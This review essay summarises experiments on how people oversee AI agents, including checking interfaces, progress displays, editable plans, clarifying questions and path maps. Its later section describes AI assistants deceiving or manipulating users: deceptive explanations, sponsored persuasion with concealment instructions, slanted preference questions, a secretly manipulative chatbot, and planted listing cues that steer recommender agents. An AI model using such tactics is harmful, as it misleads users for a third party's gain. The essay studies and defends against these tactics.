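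People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed a defect. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 (79%) of the 43 silent defects they failed to fix. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were a somewhat better guide, averaging 4.14 for the defects they fixed and 3.49 for the others. Of the 16 people who fixed only one of their two silent defects, 10 said they had been more thorough on the one they fixed. People could apparently tell roughly how thoroughly they had checked, but not whether they had checked the right thing.

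People spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code, so the figures don't show that looking for five more minutes would have revealed the defect.

Neither gaze data nor heart and breathing data reliably predicted when someone would miss a defect. People spent 62% of their time not typing when they succeeded, compared with 43% when they failed, possibly because they were reading or thinking. A product that measured oversight by counting clicks could therefore mistake careful users for inattentive ones.

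Dissanayake and colleagues also looked at whether a visible failure makes people more careful afterward. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This may mean that a failure restores attention only briefly. But if attention had merely returned to normal, people should have fixed about four of the 11, since they fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round. Only six people had a correct task in between, and the researchers treat the result as suggestive.

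Feedback had a clearer effect. After three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had worked, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They did extra checks about as often as before, but more of those checks addressed the task's requirements, and more people understood the results. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, and some probably came from suspicion. One participant said the feedback suggested "a trap in the questions". Outside a laboratory, users may never find out which errors they missed.

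### Updates during the run

Checking afterward comes too late if the agent has already done something irreversible, and waiting in silence is unpleasant. *What Are You Doing?* (Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues, 2026) tested progress updates with 45 employees of a car company. They sat in a stationary mock-up of a car and gave requests to a voice assistant. In half of the tasks, the assistant said nothing until it had finished. In the other half, it reported its plans and findings about every five seconds, in speech and on a screen. The assistant took 26 or 45 seconds to finish a task, whether or not it gave updates. For half of the tasks, participants also had to keep a simulated car in its lane.

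The updates made the assistant seem faster, by about 1.2 points on a seven-point scale, and raised trust by about 0.3 points. They also lowered mental load by about 4 points out of 100, mainly by reducing frustration, although the researchers had expected them to increase it. These benefits held whether or not people were driving. They resemble the labor illusion that Buell and Norton found with travel websites.

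The experiment can't show whether the extra trust was justified, because the assistant followed a script with no planted errors. The study also relied on participants' ratings and didn't report how well they drove, so it can't show that the updates were safe. The updates could still give drivers more control. In the longer task, the assistant announced the address it had found in a contact's email well before it started the navigation. A driver who knew that the contact had moved could have objected then, but the study didn't test whether drivers would notice such a mistake.

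In interviews, participants said they would want plenty of detail from a new assistant and less once it had proved reliable. They made exceptions for ambiguous requests, where they wanted the assistant to ask, and for higher-stakes actions such as sending emails. They made these predictions after about an hour with a prototype, and might want something different after a month.

Following these preferences is risky because repeated success already makes people check less. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." If the interface also removes detail, the agent may not explain an unusual task and the user may not check it. The exceptions that Kirmayr's participants made offer a better rule. As trust grows, an agent could drop routine progress reports but still announce assumptions and irreversible actions.

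Spoken updates every five seconds would be too distracting during a task that takes half an hour. For agents that run in the background, *Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a small window that stays on the screen while the user does something else. The window shows a one-line status, a thumbnail of the agent's screen and a color that shifts from green through yellow and orange to red as errors accumulate. When the user returns to the agent, the system replays what happened with a spoken or written summary.

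In an experiment on the Sidekick design, 30 people solved arithmetic problems while an agent copied students' scores into a spreadsheet. The researchers made the agent introduce two errors into each column. Participants used an ordinary chat log, the log plus a small window with a text status and a fixed color, or the full Sidekick design.

| Display | Errors left in the spreadsheet | Total score on both tasks |
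|---|---|---|
| Chat log | 2.51 | 148.3 |
| Log plus text status | 2.32 | 138.9 |
| Sidekick | 1.31 | 162.6 |

With Sidekick, people left about half as many errors as with the chat log, without spending noticeably more time monitoring the agent or doing worse at arithmetic. Workload and trust were similar with all three displays, so Sidekick, unlike the checklist with green marks, helped people correct more errors without measurably raising their trust. Its advantage over the chat log in total score was less certain (p = .079).

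The text status did no better than the log alone. Some participants had no time to read it while calculating, and one said the unchanging color "made it seem everything was fine". A display that looks the same whether or not the agent has made a mistake can be worse than no display, because people may assume that something is checking for errors.

Most participants credited Sidekick's changing colors with helping them, but the way the colors work leaves some doubt about this. A second AI model compares screenshots from before and after each action, and the window turns yellow only after more than three errors in a row, so it could stay green after a single wrong score. The thumbnails or the replay may have helped more than participants realized, but the experiment tested all the features together, so their separate effects are unknown. Some participants found the features distracting, and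 one preferred the plain chat log because it was simpler.

The result also depends on the penalty for errors. A correct score in the spreadsheet earned 3 points and a wrong one lost 12. Chang and colleagues chose this penalty because smaller ones led people in pilot tests to overlook errors and larger ones discouraged them from using the agent. This fits the idea that people weigh the effort of checking against the stakes, so Sidekick might help less with errands where mistakes seem minor. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) handles the wait differently, by giving users decisions to think about while the agent works.

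### What people can catch from a log

People most easily catch errors that contradict something they can see, such as a failed test. Errors of execution are harder to catch, because the user has to open the right screenshot and read it more carefully than the agent did. Omissions are the hardest. Every participant in the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues felt at least once that the agent hadn't been thorough enough, but one pointed out that they could check only particular facts, not whether the search was complete. A longer log of the agent's steps wouldn't solve this, because it would still leave out what the agent didn't do. This is one reason for designs such as Agentic Path Maps, which show the alternatives.

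The samples are too small to rule out that a better display would help users catch many more errors. A study would need roughly 90 independent judgments of wrong results for each interface to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 54% to 74% in the share of errors caught. The third study had 24, and several came from the same person. Most participants were technology workers, programmers, students or car-company staff, who may be better or worse at checking an agent's work than other users.

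As in the experiments with AI advice, staging so many errors probably makes people look more careful than they are. In the first aquarium study, where people ran the agent themselves and had other tasks to watch, only two of the twelve noticed the assumption about residency. The web and spreadsheet agents also ran on GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which much more capable models have since replaced. None of these experiments shows how people check an agent that is nearly always right.

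Participants in the third study took an average of 221 seconds per result with the new interface. At that pace, checking 100 results from such an agent would take about six hours. If two of the results were wrong and users caught errors at the same rate as in the study, they would find one of them.

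## Trials of designs that keep users deciding

Having users check every finished result is slow and still lets many errors through. Designers have therefore tried to involve users in the choices that depend on what the users want, such as which ticket price applies to pupils. This can happen before, during or after the agent's run.

### Editing the plan

Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) tested an editable plan with scientific researchers. Their system, *Cocoa*, works inside a document editor. When a researcher asks for help with an open question in their project notes, the agent proposes a list of steps. The researcher can rewrite, add or delete steps, or choose to do some of them personally. Once the agent has started, the researcher can also correct the output of a step, for instance by adding a paper that the search missed, and rerun the steps that follow.

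Sixteen researchers each worked on two tasks from their own projects, one using Cocoa and the other using an ordinary chat window with the same agent. They rated Cocoa easier to steer, with a median of 4 out of 5 compared with 3 for the chat. Ratings didn't differ significantly for ease of use (4 for Cocoa and 4.5 for the chat) or general usefulness (3.5 for both). Feng and colleagues conclude that Cocoa improves steering without reducing ease of use, but a trial with 16 people could easily miss a modest reduction.

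With Cocoa, people also spent less of the session passively reading output (34%, compared with 54% in the chat) and more of it correcting output or doing their own steps (15%, compared with 3%). Sessions lasted about 25 minutes either way, so the trial doesn't show whether a task takes longer with Cocoa. Users edited 28 of the 86 steps and left most of the others as the agent had proposed them. The plans may have been good, or the users may not have looked closely, but the tasks had no correct answers to check the plans against.

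*Plan-Then-Execute* had 248 online participants work through six everyday tasks with an agent that ran on GPT-3.5-turbo. The tasks, such as setting an alarm and booking flights, had correct answers. Some participants could edit the agent's plan before it started, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and some could do neither. Three of the six plans contained a flaw.

Editing mostly made good plans worse. When people could edit the alarm plan but not the actions, the plan's average quality fell from 5.0 to 4.3 out of 5, and the share of correct results fell from 95% to 75%. But editing helped with a currency exchange in which the plan put two transactions into a step that allowed only one. Nobody got a correct result from the original plan, but 10% of those who could edit it did.

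Editing also didn't help people judge which plans to trust. The researchers asked people whether they trusted each plan and counted how often they were right to trust or distrust it. The average was about 50% in every group. Half the unedited plans were good, so someone who trusted all of them would score 50%, and this is roughly what people did. Among those who couldn't edit, 81% to 97% trusted each good plan and 79% to 97% trusted each flawed one. People who edited plans were less confident in them.

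Taking part in planning also raised mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and people who took part in both stages needed about ten extra minutes in a study meant to last 30. Approving actions helped significantly with only one task, a trip to Japan for which the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. On that task, correct results rose from 6% to 23% among people who couldn't edit the plan.

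Even with a perfect plan, the agent went wrong in 235 of 717 cases, or about a third. Current agents carry out plans far more reliably.

The two trials conflict less than they seem to. Cocoa's users were working on their own research and knew things the agent didn't. Participants in the other experiment received a complete task description and had no preferences to add, so they could only look for the agent's mistakes, which they did badly. An editable plan is probably most useful to people who have knowledge or preferences to add to it. But the trials also measured different things, and Cocoa's users may have felt more in control without getting better results.

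### Asking before acting

An agent can also ask about whatever the request leaves open. Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, tested this on software tasks with missing details, using a system that separated spotting ambiguity from writing code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system solved 69.4% of the tasks, compared with 61.2% for a standard single agent. It also asked fewer questions on simple tasks than on complex ones.

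How much an answer helps an agent depends on when it arrives. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed a piece of information from each task and then supplied it at a set point in the agent's work. The table shows their results for tasks that involve using software tools. An agent counted as successful if at least one of its three attempts worked.

| When the agent got the information | Success when the goal was unclear | Success when an input was missing |
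|---|---|---|
| In the original request | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

Clarifying the goal early recovered 95% of the lost success, but clarifying it halfway through recovered only 10%. A missing input, such as which data source to use, mattered less at first because agents could sometimes find it themselves. Supplying it very late seems to have done more harm than good. Some of these figures come from only a few tasks, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single percentage.

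Gulati and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple bound,

V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t)),

where V(t) is the value of an answer at time t and C(t) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depend on the missing information. If an agent has spent half of its actions on the wrong kind of report, an answer can be worth at most half of what it was worth at the start. In the field-trip case, hardly anything depends on where the pupils live until the agent pays. A question at the checkout would therefore be worth almost as much as one at the start, and by then the agent would know that there are two prices.

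Agents don't necessarily ask questions at the right time. When Gulati and colleagues let three models ask questions freely, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, typically around the middle, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models may behave differently.

Agents can also ask too many questions. In *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026), an engineering agent that was allowed to ask questions corrected all six of its remaining misreadings, but it asked 45 questions about tasks that were already fully specified. Limiting its questions to details it had labelled as assumptions stopped the unnecessary ones, but it also led to three fewer correct results, because the agent didn't ask about some of the assumptions it had labelled.

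These benchmark scores leave out much of the burden on users. Gulati and colleagues supplied correct answers automatically, but a real user may be in a meeting or may not know the answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026) therefore studies which questions people can answer and, separately, which information helps the agent. Its user is also simulated.

*SpecEval* (2025) quotes a compromise from OpenAI's guidance for its models: instead of asking a trivial question, a model may do better to state an assumption the user can correct, and it should consider how hard a mistake would be to reverse. The teacher's agent could show one line before payment: "I used the price for state residents." That takes a few seconds to read, but it works only if the agent recognizes that it has made an assumption.

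### Decisions during the wait

In interviews for *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, 10 of 12 people who used agents daily said they often watched an agent work to catch errors or wrong assumptions. One stopped a run after seeing the agent look in the wrong folder. But they mostly found the reasoning trace illegible, and watching it felt like a waste of time. Eleven also switched to other work during waits, and seven turned to their phones or social media.

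The researchers responded with Sidecar, a panel beside the agent's chat. A second AI model reads the agent's trace and output as they appear and writes "decision cards" about choices the user's request left open. If the agent is building a tool for organizing potlucks, a card might show the formula the agent chose for the number of dishes. Other cards suggest ideas, such as keeping track of allergies. The user can ask about a card or draft an instruction for the agent's next turn. The panel can't change the agent's work, and it has no pop-ups or prompts that the user must answer.

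Sixteen employees of a large technology company each did two tasks of about 15 minutes, one with Sidecar and one without it. Half built small web tools and half made short videos. With Sidecar, they spent 13% of their waiting time on other browser tabs, compared with 35% without it. They left the agent's tab during 7 of 63 waits with Sidecar and 26 of 56 without it. The logs didn't record phone use, so they may understate how often people's attention wandered.

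Participants also said Sidecar made them consider more alternatives they wouldn't have thought of themselves (median rating 6 out of 7, compared with 4). Mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5. Six participants discovered unwanted decisions while the agent was still running. One of them said that without Sidecar, they hadn't understood what the agent was doing until they saw the finished screen.

Participants welcomed the extra effort that went into thinking about their task. The rest went into working out what a suggestion meant and how it related to the agent's work. Some cards also addressed the wrong level of detail. A designer who didn't code wanted to know where the fonts and spacing came from, but she saw cards about an algorithm that she was happy to leave to the agent. Another participant described a "loop" in which new suggestions arrived before they had finished with the last one.

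The trial didn't assess whether the finished tools and videos were better. The researchers deliberately made the tasks vague, which gave the second model plenty of decisions to find. They also tested the chat and the cards only together. Many participants paid more attention to Sidecar than to the agent's code, so a mistake that the second model overlooked might be even harder to notice than before.

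### Showing the paths not taken

After an agent finishes, Agentic Path Maps show what it would have found if it had made other reasonable choices. The teacher would see the resident and non-resident prices side by side before approving the purchase. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested the idea on data analysis, where defensible choices, such as which statistical model to use, can lead to opposite conclusions.

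The 48 participants knew some statistics but weren't experts. Each considered two questions, one about whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs and one about fights between capuchin monkeys. For each question, the researchers had nine analyses based on experts' choices, with results that ranged from negative to positive. Participants gave an estimate, looked at what they believed was an AI's work and gave a new estimate. For one question they saw only the analysis with the lowest or highest result. For the other they saw either all nine analyses or a sample of three (the lowest, middle and highest).

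The main measure was weight of advice, which captures how far people move toward a result they see:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (result shown − first estimate).

If someone guesses that an effect is 10, sees an analysis that puts it at 50 and changes their guess to 40, the weight is (40 − 10) / (50 − 10) = 0.75. The weight would be 0 if they ignored the analysis and 1 if they adopted its result. When people saw several analyses, the researchers used the value each person had moved toward.

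Seeing several analyses lowered the weight by 0.28 on average. In the example, the weight would fall from 0.75 to 0.47, and the final guess from 40 to about 29. The table shows the main changes, with the range of plausible values in parentheses. Load is rated on a scale from 1 to 9.

| Measure | Several analyses instead of one | Nine analyses instead of three |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice | −0.28 (−0.41 to −0.15) | −0.08 (−0.25 to 0.10) |
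| Review time | +138 seconds (103 to 173) | +26 seconds (−64 to 115) |
| Intrinsic load | +0.67 (0.24 to 1.09) | +0.35 (−0.56 to 1.24) |
| Extraneous load | +0.41 (0.01 to 0.80) | +0.11 (−0.77 to 0.97) |
| Germane load | +0.18 (−0.15 to 0.51) | −0.17 (−0.84 to 0.49) |

The alternatives clearly reduced people's reliance on the extreme result, but they added more than two minutes and some extra effort. It is uncertain whether they also increased germane load, the useful kind of effort. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that a sample of three may be a good compromise. That is reasonable, but every range in the last column includes zero, so the trial doesn't establish whether nine analyses are better or worse than three.

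A high weight of advice counts as overreliance here only because the single analysis was always an extreme one. An agent that picked one of the nine analyses at random would choose an extreme one about 22% of the time, and a user who adopted a result closer to the middle would be less misled. The trial therefore shows how well the design protects people in a bad case, and the average benefit would probably be smaller.

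People are unlikely to come up with the alternatives on their own. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked participants what they would try next, only six named a specific variable or model to change. Most participants preferred the display with several analyses, and some said it gave them more say in the conclusion. One chose the analysis that best matched their existing beliefs. Choosing this way is a poor way to answer a factual question, though it would be sensible for the teacher, who knows where the pupils live.

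Participants had no private facts that made one analysis right for them, so the trial didn't test whether people can find the option that suits their situation. The analyses also came from human experts, while an agent that generated its own alternatives might include bad ones or leave out the one that matters. The extra computing time would be trivial for two prices on the same page but not for nine versions of a long report.

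### Asking first or showing afterward

None of these trials compares asking users first with showing them the alternatives afterward, but the time they take can be roughly compared. If a task leaves ten choices open, asking about each would take less time than the 138 extra seconds in the Path Maps trial only if users spent under 14 seconds per question, including the time to return to what they were doing. With two open choices, the limit would be 69 seconds per question, and asking would probably be quicker. The 138 seconds comes from data analysis tasks, and comparing two ticket prices should take much less time.

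Asking first also keeps the agent from spending time on work the user will reject. Showing alternatives afterward lets people see what a choice changes. If an agent asked the teacher whether to assume state residency, the teacher might not see why it mattered, but seeing the total with and without residency would make it obvious. People may also not know what they want until they see the options.

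A sensible default would be for the agent to ask the user about choices that determine most of the later work or lead to an irreversible step, and to show its other choices afterward. A fair test would give users facts the agent doesn't have, like the teacher's knowledge of the pupils, and measure how often the final result fits those facts and how much of the user's time each design takes.

### Changing how people read

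Other designs try to make the agent's reasoning easier to read without changing its decisions. In *RETRACE*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) used one AI model to divide another's reasoning trace into phases, such as defining the problem or checking an answer, with a short summary of each. Readers can open a phase to see its parts and then the original text. One version arranges the phases as nested boxes and the other as a timeline.

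Eighteen people studied traces from DeepSeek-R1 using the timeline, the boxes and the raw text. They rated the timeline significantly easier than the raw text (6 against 4 out of 7), and the boxes significantly reduced their workload. They also tended to write better summaries of the model's strategy. With the raw text, their estimates of the share of the trace that was checking were typically off by about 15 percentage points, while with either visual version they were almost exactly right. But the visual versions displayed that share, so this mostly shows that people could read it off the screen.

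The visual traces didn't help people judge the answers. Seventeen of the 18 participants judged correctly with the raw text, 17 with the boxes and 16 with the timeline. The problems were easy to check without help, which left almost no room for improvement. Time didn't differ significantly either. All but one participant preferred one of the visual versions, but the trial doesn't show whether either would help someone notice a wrong answer to a harder problem.

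Conklin and North (2026), in *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought*, propose directing readers to the steps that most deserve attention. Each step would get a score,

S = U × D,

where U is how uncertain the step is and D is how much the later conclusions depend on it. The residency assumption should score highly because it is uncertain and the whole total depends on it. The multiplication also affects the total, but there is little doubt about it. The score resembles the rule for when checking is worthwhile, with U in place of the chance of an error and D in place of the loss. The weakness is that someone has to estimate U, and an agent that doesn't notice it is guessing will rate its guess as certain. Conklin and North present the formula as a hypothesis and say that a low score should never stop a user from inspecting a step.

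An older approach makes people think before they accept an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested "cognitive forcing" designs, such as having people make their own decision before they see the AI's. These designs reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people gave the lowest ratings to the ones that reduced it most. *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry and colleagues, 2023) tested AI explanations phrased as questions, which helped people recognize flawed logic better than explanations that told them the answer. Both approaches were designed for judging a single answer or claim, not the many steps of an agent's work.

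### Whether users will accept friction

Designers use the word "friction" for effort that an interface adds on purpose. One objection to friction is that people use agents to save effort and will switch off features that add it. One person interviewed about Sidecar expected to react to prominent suggestions with "don't tell me what to do". In *Plan-Then-Execute*, 17 of the 121 people who could edit plans never edited any, and one participant said they left most plans unchanged because "they looked fine".

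One reply is that a design meant to improve decisions should be judged by whether the user gets a more suitable result and whether the improvement is worth the time, rather than by how easy the design is to use. The visual traces were easier to read but didn't improve people's judgments, while the path maps were harder to use but made people less likely to adopt an extreme result. Effort isn't a good measure either, because editing plans was demanding and often made the plans worse.

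By that test, slowing users down can be worthwhile. If the teacher's time is worth $30 an hour, an extra 138 seconds costs $1.15, so the display would cover that cost by preventing a $200 surcharge once in about 174 purchases. But people experience the delay on every purchase and the surcharge hardly ever, so they may turn the display off even when it is worth keeping.

A milder design can prevent more mistakes than a stricter one if more users keep it on. Suppose a strict design prevents 40 of every 100 mistakes among users who keep it on, but only 30% of users do. A mild design prevents only 20 of every 100, but 80% of users keep it on. If users who turn a design off would otherwise make as many mistakes as those who keep it on, the strict design prevents 12 of every 100 mistakes overall and the mild one prevents 16. The strict design does even worse if the users who turn it off are those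 who check least.

Users accept some friction, though. Two-thirds of participants preferred the path maps despite the extra work, and Sidecar's users dismissed only 5 of its 112 suggestions, but they left most of the others unopened. Sidecar lets users ignore suggestions without penalty, which makes it less burdensome but also means they can miss an important one. For a payment or a deletion, a question that the user has to answer is safer, and users are more likely to tolerate it if the agent rarely interrupts them otherwise.

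## Experiments with explanations that work against the user

The designs so far assume that whoever builds an agent's display wants the user to choose well, but a company that earns a commission on some tickets may want the user to choose those. The company also controls both the recommendation and the explanation. Researchers have tested explanations that serve someone other than the user, first with displays they built to mislead and more recently with sponsored shopping assistants.

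### Early experiments

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, studied a model that predicts whether defendants released on bail will flee or commit another crime. They first asked 47 law students, all at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions, which facts such a model should use. The students most wanted it to use earlier jail terms and missed court dates and to ignore race and gender. The researchers then built a model that did the reverse. Forty-one of the students each saw one of four displays and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

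| What the students saw | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | 9.1% |
| An explanation with race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 10% |
| An explanation with none of these four facts | 70% |
| An explanation with jail terms and missed court dates only | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each display, but the differences are too large to put down to chance.

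The explanations that hid race and gender still matched the model's predictions about 97% to 98% of the time. Researchers call this match "fidelity", but it doesn't guarantee faithfulness, which means reflecting how the model actually makes its predictions. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this with two facts, x₁ and x₂, that always have the same value. If the model predicts "risky" whenever x₂ ≥ 0 and the explanation gives the rule as x₁ ≥ 0, the two always agree, even though the model never uses x₁. In real data, an explanation can similarly replace race with facts that correlate with it.

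Six other students could explore different explanations of the model, and only one trusted the model. The group was tiny, but it makes sense that readers who can ask their own questions are harder to mislead.

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, tested explanations written by the language model GPT-3. Each of 1,192 participants rated 20 headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). They then saw an AI's verdict on each one and could change their rating. About half of the verdicts were deceptive. Some participants saw only the verdict, such as "This is FALSE", and others also saw an explanation.

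The researchers analyzed the ratings with a regression, which estimates how much each feature of the feedback changes a rating when the other features stay the same. For false headlines, a deceptive label without an explanation raised belief by 0.71 points on the five-point scale, and a deceptive explanation added another 0.32. For true headlines, the label lowered belief by 1.72 points and the explanation lowered it by another 0.72. The total of 2.44 points is more than half the distance between "definitely true" and "definitely false". In both cases, the label accounts for about 70% of the effect and the explanation for the rest.

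Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did. They hadn't planned this comparison, and the difference may simply be because people who already lean toward the truth have less room to move further toward it.

Explanations that didn't logically support the verdict were less convincing, and belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower with them than with logically valid explanations. Scoring well on a test of reflective thinking gave no clear protection. When the AI gave a deceptive explanation, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline believed it slightly more than others did.

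Self-rated knowledge may be a poor measure of knowledge. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, found that people who based their trust on the explanation trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones, while people who relied on what they already knew were much warier of wrong answers. Harder questions made people more vulnerable.

### A shopping assistant with sponsors

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, ran two preregistered experiments. In total, 2,012 American eBook readers each chose a book to receive from a catalog of 5,495. The system treated a random fifth of the displayed books as sponsored.

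Some people used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. Everyone else talked to an assistant that ran on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. One of the assistant's four versions put sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. The other three tried to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. One of these three came with a warning that it would promote some books and a "Sponsored" label beside each promoted book. Another had instructions to hide its persuasion.

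| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detected the promotion | Change in people keeping their book after learning the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Neutral chat | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Persuasive chat | 61.2% | 17.9% | About −5 points |
| Persuasive chat with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Persuasive chat with concealment | 40.7% | 9.5% | About −5 points |

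If people had chosen at random, 20% would have picked a sponsored book. Chatting instead of searching made no clear difference by itself, but persuasion nearly tripled the share who chose one. The detection score is the share of the books a person named as promoted that were actually sponsored, and it is zero for anyone who noticed no bias. In the persuasive chat without labels, only 22.3% of people noticed any bias, though those who did usually named the right books. Persuasion changed about 39 in every 100 choices compared with search, so many of the people it influenced can't have noticed the bias.

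The share of sponsored choices was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Based on the paper's standard errors, the true effect could range from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1. Even a 12-point fall would have left nearly half of people choosing a sponsored book. The experiment tested the warning and labels only in combination, about two weeks after it tested the version without them.

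Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the label but didn't connect it to the assistant's advice. The label marked a book as sponsored but didn't show which sentences were meant to sell it. When the labels were shown, the assistants sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

People may also have had little reason to act on the label. For each request, the system found the five closest matches and chose one at random to be sponsored, so the sponsored book was usually about as suitable as the others. Someone who found it appealing could reasonably ignore the sponsorship. The detection score may also understate what people knew, because someone who saw the labels might think the promotion was openly disclosed and so report no bias.

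The assistants praised sponsored books almost every time. But users were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the assistant added caveats about the other books or described them flatly. This is a correlation, because the researchers didn't control which tactics the assistants used. In the persuasive chat without labels, descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. The assistants rarely stated outright falsehoods, so a user who checked every sentence would have found little wrong.

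Measured satisfaction didn't clearly fall. People who used a chat were more satisfied than people who searched. When offered a dollar instead of their book, between 30.3% and 38.7% of each group kept the book, and the groups didn't differ significantly. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the assistants had created genuine conviction. That conviction can't have been very strong, because most people in every group took the dollar, although the books in the catalog cost $7.40 on average. The sponsored books were about as suitable as the others, so the study also provides little evidence about sponsors whose products are worse or more expensive.

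When people learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 points in each persuasive version. The drop was just as large among those who had seen the warning and labels, which suggests the labels hadn't conveyed what the full account did.

*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes a study in which Wu and colleagues gently nudged 23 models to promote sponsored flights. Most recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. The paper reports that a short request for a table stopped sponsored recommendations in twelve models. A table gives every option the same columns, which leaves less room to undersell some of them, but it can't help if the best flight is missing from it.

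### Steering through the questions an agent asks

An agent can steer users through its choice of question, even though asking users what they want is one of the more promising ways to keep them in control. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) tested this with simulated users. One model asked a single question about the user's preferences. A separate recommender saw the products and the user's answer but didn't know which product had a sponsor.

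In one example, headphones A cost 103 and score 9 out of 10 on one feature (call it sound), 4 for comfort and 6 for battery life. Headphones B cost 114 and score 4, 10 and 6. The value of a product to a user is

U = w₁v₁/10 + w₂v₂/10 + w₃v₃/10 − e/400,

where each v is a score, each w is how much the user cares about that feature, and e is the extra cost over the cheapest option. For a user who puts 68% of the weight on sound, 22% on comfort and 10% on battery life, A is worth 0.76 and B about 0.52.

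If B's maker is the sponsor, the agent can ask, "Which matters more, comfort or battery life?" The user truthfully answers comfort, and the recommender picks B. A user who weights comfort at 68% and sound at 22% would give the same answer, and B is better for that user. Nobody could tell from the conversation which of the two users had lost out.

Across 40 test cases, the recommender chose the sponsored product 40% of the time after a neutral question and 70% of the time after a question designed to favor the sponsor. The slanted question led to a worse choice in 12 cases and never to a better one. An AI judge looked at 20 of these recommendations and found them all consistent with the user's answer.

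Because the recommender had no information about the sponsor, even a perfectly faithful account of its reasoning would have left the sponsor out. The user would have to notice that none of the agent's questions covered sound, or bring up sound unprompted.

Li explicitly told the questioning model to leave out the rival's strength. When Li told the model only that the platform would benefit from one product, the recommendations didn't change. All the cases followed one simple template and the users were simulated, so the test shows that this kind of steering is possible, but not how common it is or how well it would work on people.

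### Naming tactics during the conversation

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested a more detailed disclosure. They had 488 people ask a chatbot for advice on a topic such as managing money. The chatbot, which they adapted from *The Hidden Puppet Master*, had secret instructions to push each person toward a harmful belief, such as that high-risk decisions are good. About half used an ordinary chat, and the others used DISARM, an interface that exposes the chatbot's tactics.

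After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM interrupted with a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under a reply identified emotional, cognitive or social pressure. When the user clicked on the reply, DISARM highlighted the relevant phrase, named the tactic (such as flattery) and described the hidden aim it might serve.

Participants rated their belief in the harmful claim from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Belief rose by 15.3 points in the ordinary chat and by 3.3 points with DISARM, a reduction of 78%. DISARM helped much more clearly than the "Sponsored" labels did. This may be because DISARM identified particular words and their purpose, but the two tasks also differed, since people have more reason to resist a harmful belief than a sponsored book they like.

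The study didn't test false alarms. DISARM took its tags from the chatbot's plan, which listed the tactic it was going to use. A real interface would have to infer tactics from the text. Smith and colleagues tried this with a language model and measured its agreement with two human judges on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's agreement with the judges was between 0.01 and 0.11, and the judges agreed with each other only moderately (0.35 to 0.49).

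False alarms could easily outnumber correct warnings, even with a much better detector. If 1 in 100 replies were manipulative, and the detector caught 90% of those but wrongly flagged 5% of honest replies, then out of 1,000 replies it would flag 9 manipulative ones and about 50 honest ones. Only around 15% of its warnings would be correct.

Every chatbot in the experiment was manipulative, so distrusting everything the chatbot wrote was a good strategy. DISARM lowered ratings of the chatbot's intentions from 5.02 to 3.51 out of 7, and people also found it less capable and were less willing to act on its advice. With an honest chatbot, the same distrust would make people less likely to use good advice. The researchers also didn't test the opening notice alone, which may have caused much of the effect.

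An early version of DISARM had a side panel that listed every tactic, but people found it overwhelming and rarely used it, so the researchers removed it. They also worry about a "protective honeypot", in which warnings make people feel safe enough to keep talking to a chatbot they should leave. Participants had to send at least seven messages, so the study couldn't show whether people would leave. Of the messages participants sent while using DISARM, 40.5% showed no resistance and only 4.6% challenged the chatbot's motives.

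### Influence from outside

People outside the company can also shape an agent's explanations. If an agent reveals which product features it favors, sellers can write their listings to match without improving the product. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) finds that misleading cues planted in the descriptions of weaker options can make agents pass over the best one. The agent may then sincerely give the planted cue as its reason. Explaining one decision to the user who asked for it reveals less than publishing the agent's whole decision rule, though sellers can pose as users.

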